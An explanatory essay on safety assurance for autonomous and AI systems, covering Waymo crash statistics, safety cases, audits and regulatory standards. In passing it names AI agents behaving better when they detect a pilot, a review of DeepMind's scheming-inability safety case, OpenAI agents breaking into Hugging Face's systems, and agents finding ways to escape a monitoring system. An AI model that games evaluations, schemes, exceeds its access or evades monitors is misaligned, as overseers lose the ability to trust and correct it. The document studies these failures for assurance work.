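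In 2013, US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers were.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, calculated how much prior evidence could reduce the required test distance. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, perhaps because a simple, well-verified braking system backs up the learned software. That confidence equals odds of 9 to 1, and 95 percent confidence requires 19 to 1. Cars with the human death rate would have a 47 percent chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while the much safer cars would almost certainly do so. Driving that distance without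 a death would therefore raise the odds to 9 divided by 0.47, or about 19 to 1. An assessor who starts with only 10 percent confidence needs 476 million miles, more than the classical calculation requires.

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in five US urban areas without a human driver. Its published comparison covers crashes of any cause, including those that were another driver's fault.

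| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row represents about three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had 58. The calculation used for Anthropic's three incidents gives a plausible upper limit of 7.75 expected crashes, which is still 87 percent below the human benchmark.

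Waymo counts its own crashes using reports that the federal government requires, and other researchers can download the data. The crash rates for human drivers come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates by where its cars drive in each city, because some districts are more dangerous than others. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because about a third of them aren't reported to the police. The comparison can't adjust for the time of day, and the cities have little snow.

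The safety specialist Phil Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, says it is unfair to compare new robotaxis with a human fleet that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The comparison with newer cars answers much of the objection about old cars, but not the one about drunk drivers.

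An independent study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), reached a similar conclusion from a smaller record of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates from the federal reports and kept only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because the government doesn't require them to disclose their mileage.

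Waymo does not yet make a separate claim about deaths, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, from the Arizona news site Tucson.com, reports one death in federal records for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. Whether this death breaks a fatality-free record depends on the definition of a mishap. Waymo's tables include every crash in which its car was struck, while Bishop and colleagues count only mishaps that the self-driving function causes.

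Even if this was the only death in the 271.3 million miles, the low count could be due to chance. A fleet as dangerous as the average US driver in 2013 would average about three deaths over that distance and would have a 21 percent chance of one or none. The evidence that Waymo reduces injuries is therefore much stronger than the direct evidence that it reduces deaths.

### What must stay the same

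These calculations assume that the system and its surroundings don't change, that mishaps are independent, and that someone notices each mishap promptly.

Waymo pools miles from many software releases because splitting them by release would leave too little data for each. The pooled record shows how the service has performed on average, but a new release could be worse. An AI agent might perform worse after a pilot even without an update, if it behaves better when it recognises signs of a pilot, such as a small number of customers and a reviewer who reads every decision.

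Results from limited use also apply to later use only if the mix of demands stays the same. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict winter conditions, and point out that one test car can't sample every region where a fleet will later operate. A pilot of the refund agent at one branch may attract no organised fraud because there is too little money to steal. Once the agent handles refunds for the whole company, fraudsters have more reason to look for a weakness that existed during the pilot.

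Bishop and colleagues consider it a tolerable approximation to treat rare mishaps as independent. But vehicles that run the same software can all meet the same problem at once. Koopman gives the example of robotaxis that block intersections during a power cut. A million trips without a mishap may include no power cut, and the first power cut could then cause trouble across a city.

Slow detection weakens the evidence from a clean record and can increase losses. Suppose the retailer learns of a wrongful refund only when auditors review the accounts two months later. After six months with no wrongful refunds found, only the first four months are known to be clean. If the monthly number of requests has grown steadily from zero, those four months contain only 44 percent of all requests. By the time the auditors find a fault, the agent may have been repeating it for two months.

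Poor records can mislead an assessor even when someone notices every failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* examines logs that record failures of a car's safety monitor, but not whether it missed a hazard or braked for no reason. Assessors who fill this gap with seemingly cautious assumptions can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Labelling the failures is also difficult, because a safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't show that it needed to brake.

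### Carrying evidence across updates

A company that releases software each month can accumulate a long safety record only if an old version's record counts toward the new one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much it counts. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95 percent confidence given the strong prior belief described above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, it needs about 19 million. At 80 percent, it needs about 170 million, because doubts about the old version and the update can together lower the initial confidence in the new one to 70 percent.

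A very long clean record for the old version can lower confidence in the new one. If the old version is almost perfect, the new one has little room to match it, so the general belief that updates are usually improvements becomes less credible in this case. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, found that more clean use of the old version always raises confidence in the new one if the assessor believes that the new one is probably no worse, however good the old one was. If the assessor is 99 percent sure of this, confidence in the new version at release approaches 99 percent as the old version's clean record grows.

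Some updates justify believing that the system is at least as safe as before. If the retailer adds a second payment gate that can only refuse payments, any payment that breaks the cap under the new arrangement would also have broken it under the old one. The remaining doubt is whether the engineers installed the second gate correctly. Retraining the agent offers no such guarantee.

### Who carries the early risk

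Koopman's main objection, in the talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), is that bootstrapping from incident-free miles exposes other road users to undue risk while the evidence accumulates, even when it starts from a belief that the system is probably perfect. Releasing an update in phases has the same problem. The slides *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) conclude that "safety testing" without a driver in the car is itself unsafe.

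In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a carmaker is 80 percent confident that its cars have an accident rate near the human average, and it wants 90 percent confidence at each stage of testing. After one car runs for a month without an accident, the maker may run three cars for a month, and then nine for a little over four months. But there is no earlier driving record to support the first month, so confidence at that stage is only the 80 percent the maker started with. If the car has a serious fault, the people who share the road with it that month face the risk, although they never agreed to take part in a test and gain nothing if it succeeds.

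The mathematics can't determine whether that risk is acceptable, but it does support Koopman's proposal to bootstrap from the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough, instead of from miles driven. In the table of prior probabilities, most of the confidence about any long period comes from evidence the assessor had before it began. A maker with strong engineering evidence needs fewer risky miles, but a maker without it can't compensate by expanding slowly.

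Koopman also objects to judging the result by a single average. If driverless cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim was a child on a school crossing hit by a car that ran a red light, few people would consider those cars safe enough. Waymo's published figures show no sign of such a shift of harm towards pedestrians, since its injury crashes involving them are 93 percent below the human benchmark. But the figures exclude dangerous behaviour, such as passing a stopped school bus, when nobody is injured. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Koopman argues that overall safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down such cases.

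### How people came to know that airliners are safe

Most airliners have been as reliable as experts predicted before they entered service, even though no test can show that a system meets aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) argues that these predictions succeed because they rest on the long service of earlier aircraft, although regulators present them as results of tests and models.

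A new airliner differs very little from its predecessors. Manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Thousands of similar airliners fly for most of every day, so rare faults eventually appear. The industry investigates each accident and changes the design. After two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the windows, which pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Such lessons remain useful only if the next aircraft is similar enough.

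Concorde, the supersonic airliner, was an exception, with a new wing shape, new alloys and a much higher cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights in 27 years, compared with about 232 million for the Boeing 737 over the same period. One crash, in 2000, made Concorde's accident rate at least ten times that of conventional airliners. Even without that crash, 50,000 flights would support only an upper bound of about 6 accidents per 100,000 flights, by the rule of three.

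Downer's account also fits the 737 MAX. Earlier 737s had an enormous service record, but it contained no evidence about MCAS, the flight-control program involved in both MAX crashes. That record could support confidence in the new model only if the changes did no harm. An assessor must make the same assumption when using evidence gathered before a software update to judge the updated system.

A popular AI model can accumulate experience much faster than an airliner, since it may handle millions of requests a day. But that experience soon becomes less relevant, because developers often replace a model within months, and its successor can differ in ways that nobody can list. They could keep one version in service for years, as aircraft makers do, but would have to give up improvements that customers want. Aviation also gained much of its knowledge from fatal crashes. An industry can learn this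 way only if society can absorb each accident and the industry can correct the fault before it causes another.

### Bounded mishaps and reversible releases

Staged use limits the number of demands, but the harm also depends on how bad one mishap can be. If an operator stops the system at the first mishap and the guarantee for the next stage is 97.4 percent, the expected loss is at most 2.6 percent of the worst loss one mishap can cause. If the retailer's worst mishap costs $20,000, that limit is about $520. For a system that could kill a million people in a single mishap, the same guarantee would allow an expected 26,000 deaths. When nobody can bound the worst mishap, a small pilot may be no safer than a large one. The cybersecurity tests of 2026 had a limited number of runs, but some agents still reached other organisations' systems.

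The operator must also be able to stop the system. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. According to Tucson.com, federal data showed no incidents with Waymo cars at freeway construction sites in Phoenix. Waymo could pause the service because it controls every car. Stopping a service doesn't undo harm already done, so a release counts as reversible only if the operator can detect a fault and withdraw the system before the damage becomes unacceptable.

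An AI company can keep this ability by running the model on its own computers. It can begin with selected testers, or with a government that examines the model before release, and then admit more users in stages. It can limit how many requests each person makes, watch for misuse, and replace or withdraw the model. These measures still fail if someone steals the model, or if a user obtains instructions for a weapon in the first hour.

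Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, gives up most of this control. Anyone can copy the weights and run the model privately, so the developer can no longer count the demands, learn of every mishap or recall the copies. In the formula for confidence bootstrapping, m then has no limit, and as m grows the guarantee falls towards p, the assessor's initial probability that the model has no fault. Even that figure applies only to the model the developer tested, and users can retrain their copies to remove the safeguards.

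Publishing a model's weights, unlike limiting access to the model, lets outside researchers study it directly and means users don't depend on one company to keep it available. If the model's worst mishap would be small, those benefits may justify giving up control. If the worst mishap could be catastrophic, it matters that a developer can start with limited access and publish the weights later, but can't take them back once they're published.

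## What safety cases and audits add

The retailer now has three kinds of evidence about its refund agent: a proof about the payment gate, 10,000 clean tests, and a list of what the agent's accounts can reach. The manager can't decide whether to switch the agent on from any one of them alone. A safety case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a decision like this.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. The writer of a safety case breaks the top claim into sub-claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. The writer also states the context, which is the system, setting and use that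 the case covers.

### A safety case for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer wants to run the agent at one branch for a month. The top claim is that the agent grants a wrongful refund on fewer than one request in 1,000 and that, if it goes badly wrong, the company loses at most $40,000 before staff stop it. The context is version 3 of the agent, which can request refunds and send replies that staff have written in advance.

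| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Wrongful refunds are rarer than one in 1,000 | 10,000 tests on past requests without a failure |
| Refunds never exceed $20,000 in a calendar day | The proof about the payment gate |
| The agent can cost the company money only through the gate | An engineer's inspection of every account and tool the agent can use |
| Staff discover a serious fault by the next morning and stop the agent | A drill in which staff found planted false refunds in the log and switched the agent off |

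The $40,000 limit follows from the last three sub-claims. A fault that begins just after one morning's check lasts until the next morning, so it spans two calendar days, and the gate allows $20,000 on each. If an assessor is 99 percent sure of each of the three, the chance that at least one is false is at most 3 percent, so the assessor can be at least 97 percent confident in the limit.

A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. Here, the drill took place on a Tuesday, but nobody reads the log over a holiday weekend. A fault that begins after Friday's check can run until Tuesday morning, which spans five calendar days, and the company can lose $100,000. The proof is still correct, the inspection was accurate and the staff did pass the drill. But the drill supports a claim only about working days, and the safety case requires one that covers every day. The loss limit depends on all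 three sub-claims, so if this one fails, the top claim fails too.

The retailer could repair the case by having the gate refuse all payments starting 24 hours after the last check. A fault that began on Friday would then run only until Saturday morning, which restores the $40,000 limit, although someone must also verify the new rule. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want developers to search for defeaters and record how they resolved each one, so that reviewers can see which doubts they considered. They attach probabilities only to cases that are already sound, because correct arithmetic can still produce an unjustified result. The 97 percent figure was unjustified because the drill did not support 99 percent confidence in the last sub-claim.

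A safety case can also fail when its context changes. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on another company's model, which that company may update without notice. After such an update, the retailer's agent would no longer be version 3, the version its safety case covers.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably come into contact with a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed the year before, was meant to find hazards of this kind but had missed this one. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, investigated why and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

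*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's executive summary, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and the fatal hazard was in both groups. BAE did not tell its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how much work remained, and the ministry's project team later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

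Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But the aircraft and its use had changed in that time. The fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling, and the manufacturer had installed the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989. The air force had also begun to use the fleet much more heavily in the late 1990s.

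*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech by Haddon-Cave (2017), lists wider faults in military safety cases. The people writing them set out to argue that equipment was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. Consultants wrote many of the cases without having seen the equipment, and very few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew its safety case existed.

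### Confirmation bias and the defenders' answers

The engineer Nancy Leveson criticised the method more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her best-known objection is that confirmation bias leads people who must argue that a system is safe to tend to seek evidence that it is and ignore evidence that it isn't. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), she also objected to attempts to provide assurance after the fact.

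Peter Wilkinson, who had helped develop the safety case rules for North Sea oil platforms, replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts the point about bias but says it is why British and Australian regulators must rigorously challenge each case. He also disputes Leveson's statement that offshore oil and some other industries had much higher accident rates with safety cases, saying he could find no source for it. The British figures he cites begin several years after the rules took effect, so they cannot show whether accidents fell when the rules came in.

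Researchers who promote safety cases concede that their benefits are largely unproven. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) found little systematic research on whether the method improves safety, and much of what existed relied on interviews and anecdotes. They say most other safety methods have the same problem, because their effects are very hard to measure. They reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but consider confirmation bias a credible one.

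Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Wilkinson's answer is that someone else will challenge the safety case, so much depends on how well they do it. QinetiQ had the official role of challenging the Nimrod safety case, which was still seriously flawed, so appointing a challenger is not enough.

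Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" and concluded that a careful one would have prevented the crash. He recommended that the armed forces and their regulator write safety cases instead of manufacturers, and that they call them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming safety. An AI company that writes the safety case for its own model is in the same position BAE was in.

### Safety cases for advanced AI

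In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed four arguments that a developer might make for the safety of an advanced AI system: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it would behave well even though it could do harm, and a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. The refund agent's case relies mainly on outside controls, because the gate limits losses whatever the agent does. A developer who relies on an AI adviser also needs a safety case for the adviser. Also in 2024, Marie Buhl and colleagues described the scope, objectives, arguments and evidence that make up a safety case for such systems, and considered how companies and governments could use one.

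These proposals were influential. Anthropic and Google DeepMind mention safety cases in their safety policies, and Britain's AISI has published outline cases that build on Clymer's categories.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this work uses the method's name but leaves out much of its engineering. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the case for it. The AI proposals mostly start with a finished model and rely on testers having found nothing dangerous. They cover choices made before and during training, and what happens between release and retirement, in much less depth. If the case for the refund agent had begun earlier, its developers might have considered whether the agent needs to read customers' own words at all, since those words can contain false instructions.

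Feakins and colleagues also found a published outline that offers evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" but no argument for why that evidence is sufficient.

Both 2024 papers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues reply that this justification fails if AI developers do not adopt the techniques those industries use. It is weak even if they do, because there was little evidence that safety cases work, as Feakins's co-author Habli had helped show in 2020.

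Feakins and colleagues are less persuasive when they object to another suggestion by Clymer and colleagues, that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case. They answer that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were meant to replace safety cases. But the ministry rejected Haddon-Cave's renamed safety case, which does not show that reviewers gain nothing from an opposing argument. A review published in April 2026 suggests that they can gain a good deal.

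### A review of DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind had published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It claimed that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. In outline, the argument was:

1. To cause severe harm this way, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in.
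2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's scheming inability safety case. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. To counter confirmation bias, the reviewers tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as Leveson had recommended.

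They first found that the top claim was unclear. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". It said the case covered "internal deployment", but not whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not specify whether the system included tools and long-term memory.

The reviewers then challenged the first premise, which DeepMind had supported partly by claiming that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. The update went out through a trusted channel and the usual controls failed, so no stealth was needed. Their other example, the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, is weaker because it falls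 below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight can fail but not how often it would miss deliberate sabotage.

DeepMind's conclusion could still hold despite the CrowdStrike example. If a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming, and this model lacks it, then it cannot cause such harm, even if doing so would take little stealth. The safety case would then depend on the tests of situational awareness.

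### How strongly a result supports a claim

To weigh those tests, Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. For a claim C and evidence E, the likelihood ratio is

P(E | C) / P(E | not C).

A ratio of 1 means the evidence does not help decide whether the claim is true. The larger the ratio, the more strongly the evidence supports the claim. The odds on the claim after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

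Suppose a model fails every task in a set of stealth tests. The first claim to assess is the narrow one that it cannot reliably do these tasks. The chance of failing them all might be 95 percent if the claim is true and 5 percent if it is false. That ratio of 19 to 1 would make an assessor who began with even odds 95 percent confident in the claim.

The broader claim is that the model lacks the stealth to do harm in real use. If so, its chance of failing every task might again be 95 percent. But a model with enough stealth might also fail them all, perhaps because the tasks were unlike real use, it lacked suitable tools or it failed on purpose. If the chance of that is 40 percent, the ratio of the two chances is only about 2.4, and the failures raise the assessor's confidence in the claim from 50 to 70 percent.

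A second set of tests with the same ratio would raise confidence in the broader claim to 85 percent if it were independent of the first. If the model fails both sets for the same reason, confidence stays at 70 percent. A high ratio also does not guarantee high confidence. An assessor who initially thought the narrow claim only 1 percent likely would be 16 percent confident in it after a result with a ratio of 19.

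These numbers are invented. Barrett and colleagues gave verbal ratings instead, because probabilities would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. For both stealth and situational awareness, they judged that the results moderately confirmed the narrow claim about the tests but only weakly confirmed the claim about real use, which is the one the safety case needs. The two reviewers who did this exercise found that it sharpened their thinking but that its outputs were not directly useful.

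The reviewers also wrote three opposing arguments, one each against the case's reliance on test results, human oversight and evidence about the model alone. The third is that a company must also show that its organisation and working methods are safe, as aviation and nuclear companies must.

The reviewers judged DeepMind's paper by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. They had little contact with the company, so some of the missing analysis may exist unpublished. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and could not have found its gaps otherwise.

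### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

QinetiQ approved reports that nobody there had read. AI now makes it easy to produce a coherent safety case without anyone thinking it through. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and four others propose requiring decision-makers to demonstrate their understanding.

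One document would explain why the argument is coherent, which facts support it and which of its simplifications are accurate enough for the decision. In a second document, the decision-maker would claim to understand the case well enough to decide and would list what they do not understand. Tests would check whether they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, the retailer's manager might have to say how much the company could lose if a fault began on the Friday before a holiday. An answer of "$40,000" would show that the manager had read the original case but not understood it.

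The team tried the method on a fictional robotics company that was deciding whether to let an AI agent write its product code. Working through this example led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument. They also wrote tests of understanding, but nobody took them, so there is no evidence yet that passing such a test leads to better decisions.

### What an audit checks

An auditor can check three things in a safety case. The first is whether the company followed its process, for instance by using dated records to confirm that the retailer's staff ran the tests and held the drill. The second is whether the evidence is accurate, which the auditor can check by marking a sample of the agent's decisions again to see whether staff missed wrongful refunds. The third is whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, and only this check would reveal that a drill on a Tuesday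 does not show what would happen on a holiday weekend.

Auditors often check only the process. After a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999, a former railway inspector told the public inquiry that audits of safety cases had tended to "chase paper trails". The inspector added, in evidence that Haddon-Cave quotes, that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

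Accountants have standard terms for how much work supports an auditor's conclusion. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion, such as that the retailer's test report is accurate in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, often relying mainly on questions to staff and comparisons of figures, and states a negative conclusion, that nothing has come to the auditor's attention to suggest the report is materially wrong. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, and neither term stands for a fixed probability.

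Suppose staff marked 100 of the 10,000 test decisions wrongly. An auditor who rechecks 30 at random has a 74 percent chance of finding no errors, and could then truthfully report finding none. An auditor who rechecks 300 has only about a 5 percent chance of finding none.

The level of assurance applies only to what the auditor examined. For example, an auditor can give reasonable assurance that the retailer followed its testing plan without giving any assurance that the plan was good enough.

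### What outsiders could see at OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI invited three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), answers seven agreed questions about what the agents did and why. It offers neither of the accountants' levels of assurance.

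The agreement excluded several questions from the researchers' review: how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the security breach extended, how good the company's own investigation and planned repairs were, whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training. The researchers also did not see OpenAI's own report on the incident before it was published, and did not check its claims. Their work therefore supports conclusions about the agents' behaviour, but not about whether OpenAI's systems are now safe.

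Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) objected in a letter to OpenAI that the company had reportedly allowed researchers to see data from only one week. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the records the researchers read came from its last week. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the whole incident lasted two months, a period that OpenAI's own report covers in less depth.

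The researchers read about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and interviewed nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They had to request data because they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too, so they could not test how it would behave in circumstances other than those recorded.

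They did check whether the data were complete by tracing a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, but they could not rule out that agents had altered some records.

More time on site gave the researchers more evidence. The plan was for two days, and they began with about 285 records that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and supplied most of the remaining records on the third visit. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have seen less than a quarter of the records. On the third visit they also learned that a term they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was an agent's name.

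Three people could not read records of this length even in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

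**Independence and payment.** METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Its researchers also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

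OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report on the incident, but the researchers could tell readers whether anything important was missing. They say nothing important is missing except where the text notes it. They had less freedom in a separate review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received 61 pages, the public received a broad summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what the company had removed.

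In November, OpenAI announced longer assessments by METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company says assessors will receive source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI will choose which staff Apollo may interview and may withhold information on security or intellectual property grounds. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but these terms come from Apollo's announcement.

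Such limits weaken a favourable finding much more than an unfavourable one, because the people or records that the company withheld might have revealed a fault. In the monitoring review, the outside reviewers found several ways for agents to escape notice. OpenAI says it has since fixed all those that affect the safeguards it now uses, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

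## The standards of evidence regulators accept

An auditor can report what the evidence shows, but someone else must decide whether it is enough. Suppose the retailer had tested its refund agent on only 2,000 past requests, again without finding a wrongful refund. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of wrongful refunds is 1.5 in 1,000, so the tests don't show whether the agent meets its target of fewer than one in 1,000. The agent then stays off if its supplier has to show that it meets the target, but the retailer switches it on if a manager who objects has to show that it doesn't.

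A standard of evidence settles such cases in advance by specifying four things. The first is the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The second is the tolerated risk, here one wrongful refund in 1,000. The third is how confident the decision-maker must be that the risk is no higher than that. The 2,000 clean tests give 86 percent confidence that the agent meets its target, so it would pass if the retailer required only 80 percent. The fourth is what happens when evidence is missing. If no test included a photograph, the retailer could reject the agent, keep it away from requests with photographs, or let it handle them under supervision.

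How sure to be should depend on what each mistake costs. Let c be the probability that the agent is good enough, L the cost of switching on a bad one and B the cost of keeping a good one off. Switching it on has the lower expected cost when (1 − c)L is less than cB, which means when

c > L / (L + B).

If a wrong release would do 19 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the decision-maker should be 95 percent sure that the system is safe before releasing it. If it would do a million times as much harm, the decision-maker should be 99.9999 percent sure.

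### Civil aviation

The US airworthiness standards for large airliners require every catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as about once in a billion flight hours. They also forbid any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. The manufacturer must show that its design meets these standards before the aircraft type can be certified to carry passengers.

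Manufacturers can calculate failure rates for pumps and valves from records of earlier parts. Tests can't demonstrate such a rate for software, so the FAA accepts evidence of disciplined development instead. The industry standard, DO-178C (2011), grades software by the worst effect of its failure. The highest grade has 71 objectives, many of which require engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

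One objective requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The retailer's payment gate approves a refund if it is at most $500 and keeps the day's total within $20,000. Three tests are enough: a refund that meets both conditions, one that breaks only the first, and one that breaks only the second. None of the 71 objectives produces a failure rate, but the FAA accepts software that meets them all in a system that must meet the one-in-a-billion limit.

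How much evidence a manufacturer needs depends on how severe it judges a failure to be. Boeing had rated a malfunction of MCAS, the flight-control program involved in the 737 MAX crashes, as less than catastrophic. The ban on designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic therefore did not stop Boeing from letting MCAS act on one sensor.

This approach is hard to apply to a language model, because engineers can't trace a requirement to particular parameters.

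### Nuclear power in Britain and the United States

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act (1974) requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Under a 1949 Court of Appeal ruling, an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

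If a safety measure would cut the annual chance of a £500 million accident by one in 10,000 over a plant's remaining 20 years, the expected saving is £1 million. An operator couldn't reject the measure merely because it cost £1.5 million, but could probably reject it if it cost £100 million. The nuclear regulator's *Safety Assessment Principles* also give numerical targets. For someone living near a plant, the annual risk of death from accidents there should be below one in 10,000. If the risk is below one in a million, inspectors will not usually press for further reductions, although the legal duty remains.

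For software that matters greatly to safety, the regulator asks for two lines of argument. "Production excellence" means that the developers worked to high standards throughout. "Independent confidence building" means that people outside the development team examined and tested the finished product. If 10 percent of bad systems would pass each line and the errors were independent, only 1 percent would pass both. But if both teams relied on the same mistaken specification, the figure could stay at 10 percent.

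The international nuclear standard IEC 61226 suggests claiming a failure rate no lower than about one in 10,000 demands for a single system that depends on software. A plant that needs greater reliability must add a different kind of protection, such as the hard-wired backup at Sizewell B. Aviation regulators, by contrast, accept software in systems with far stricter targets.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act requires "adequate protection" of the public, and reactor licensing has long required applicants to show "reasonable assurance" that a plant can operate without endangering people. In 1976 a federal appeals court rejected the argument that reasonable assurance means proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In 1987 another ruling held that the regulator may not consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate, although it may consider cost when requiring protection beyond that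 level. Under British law, cost is weighed against risk from the start.

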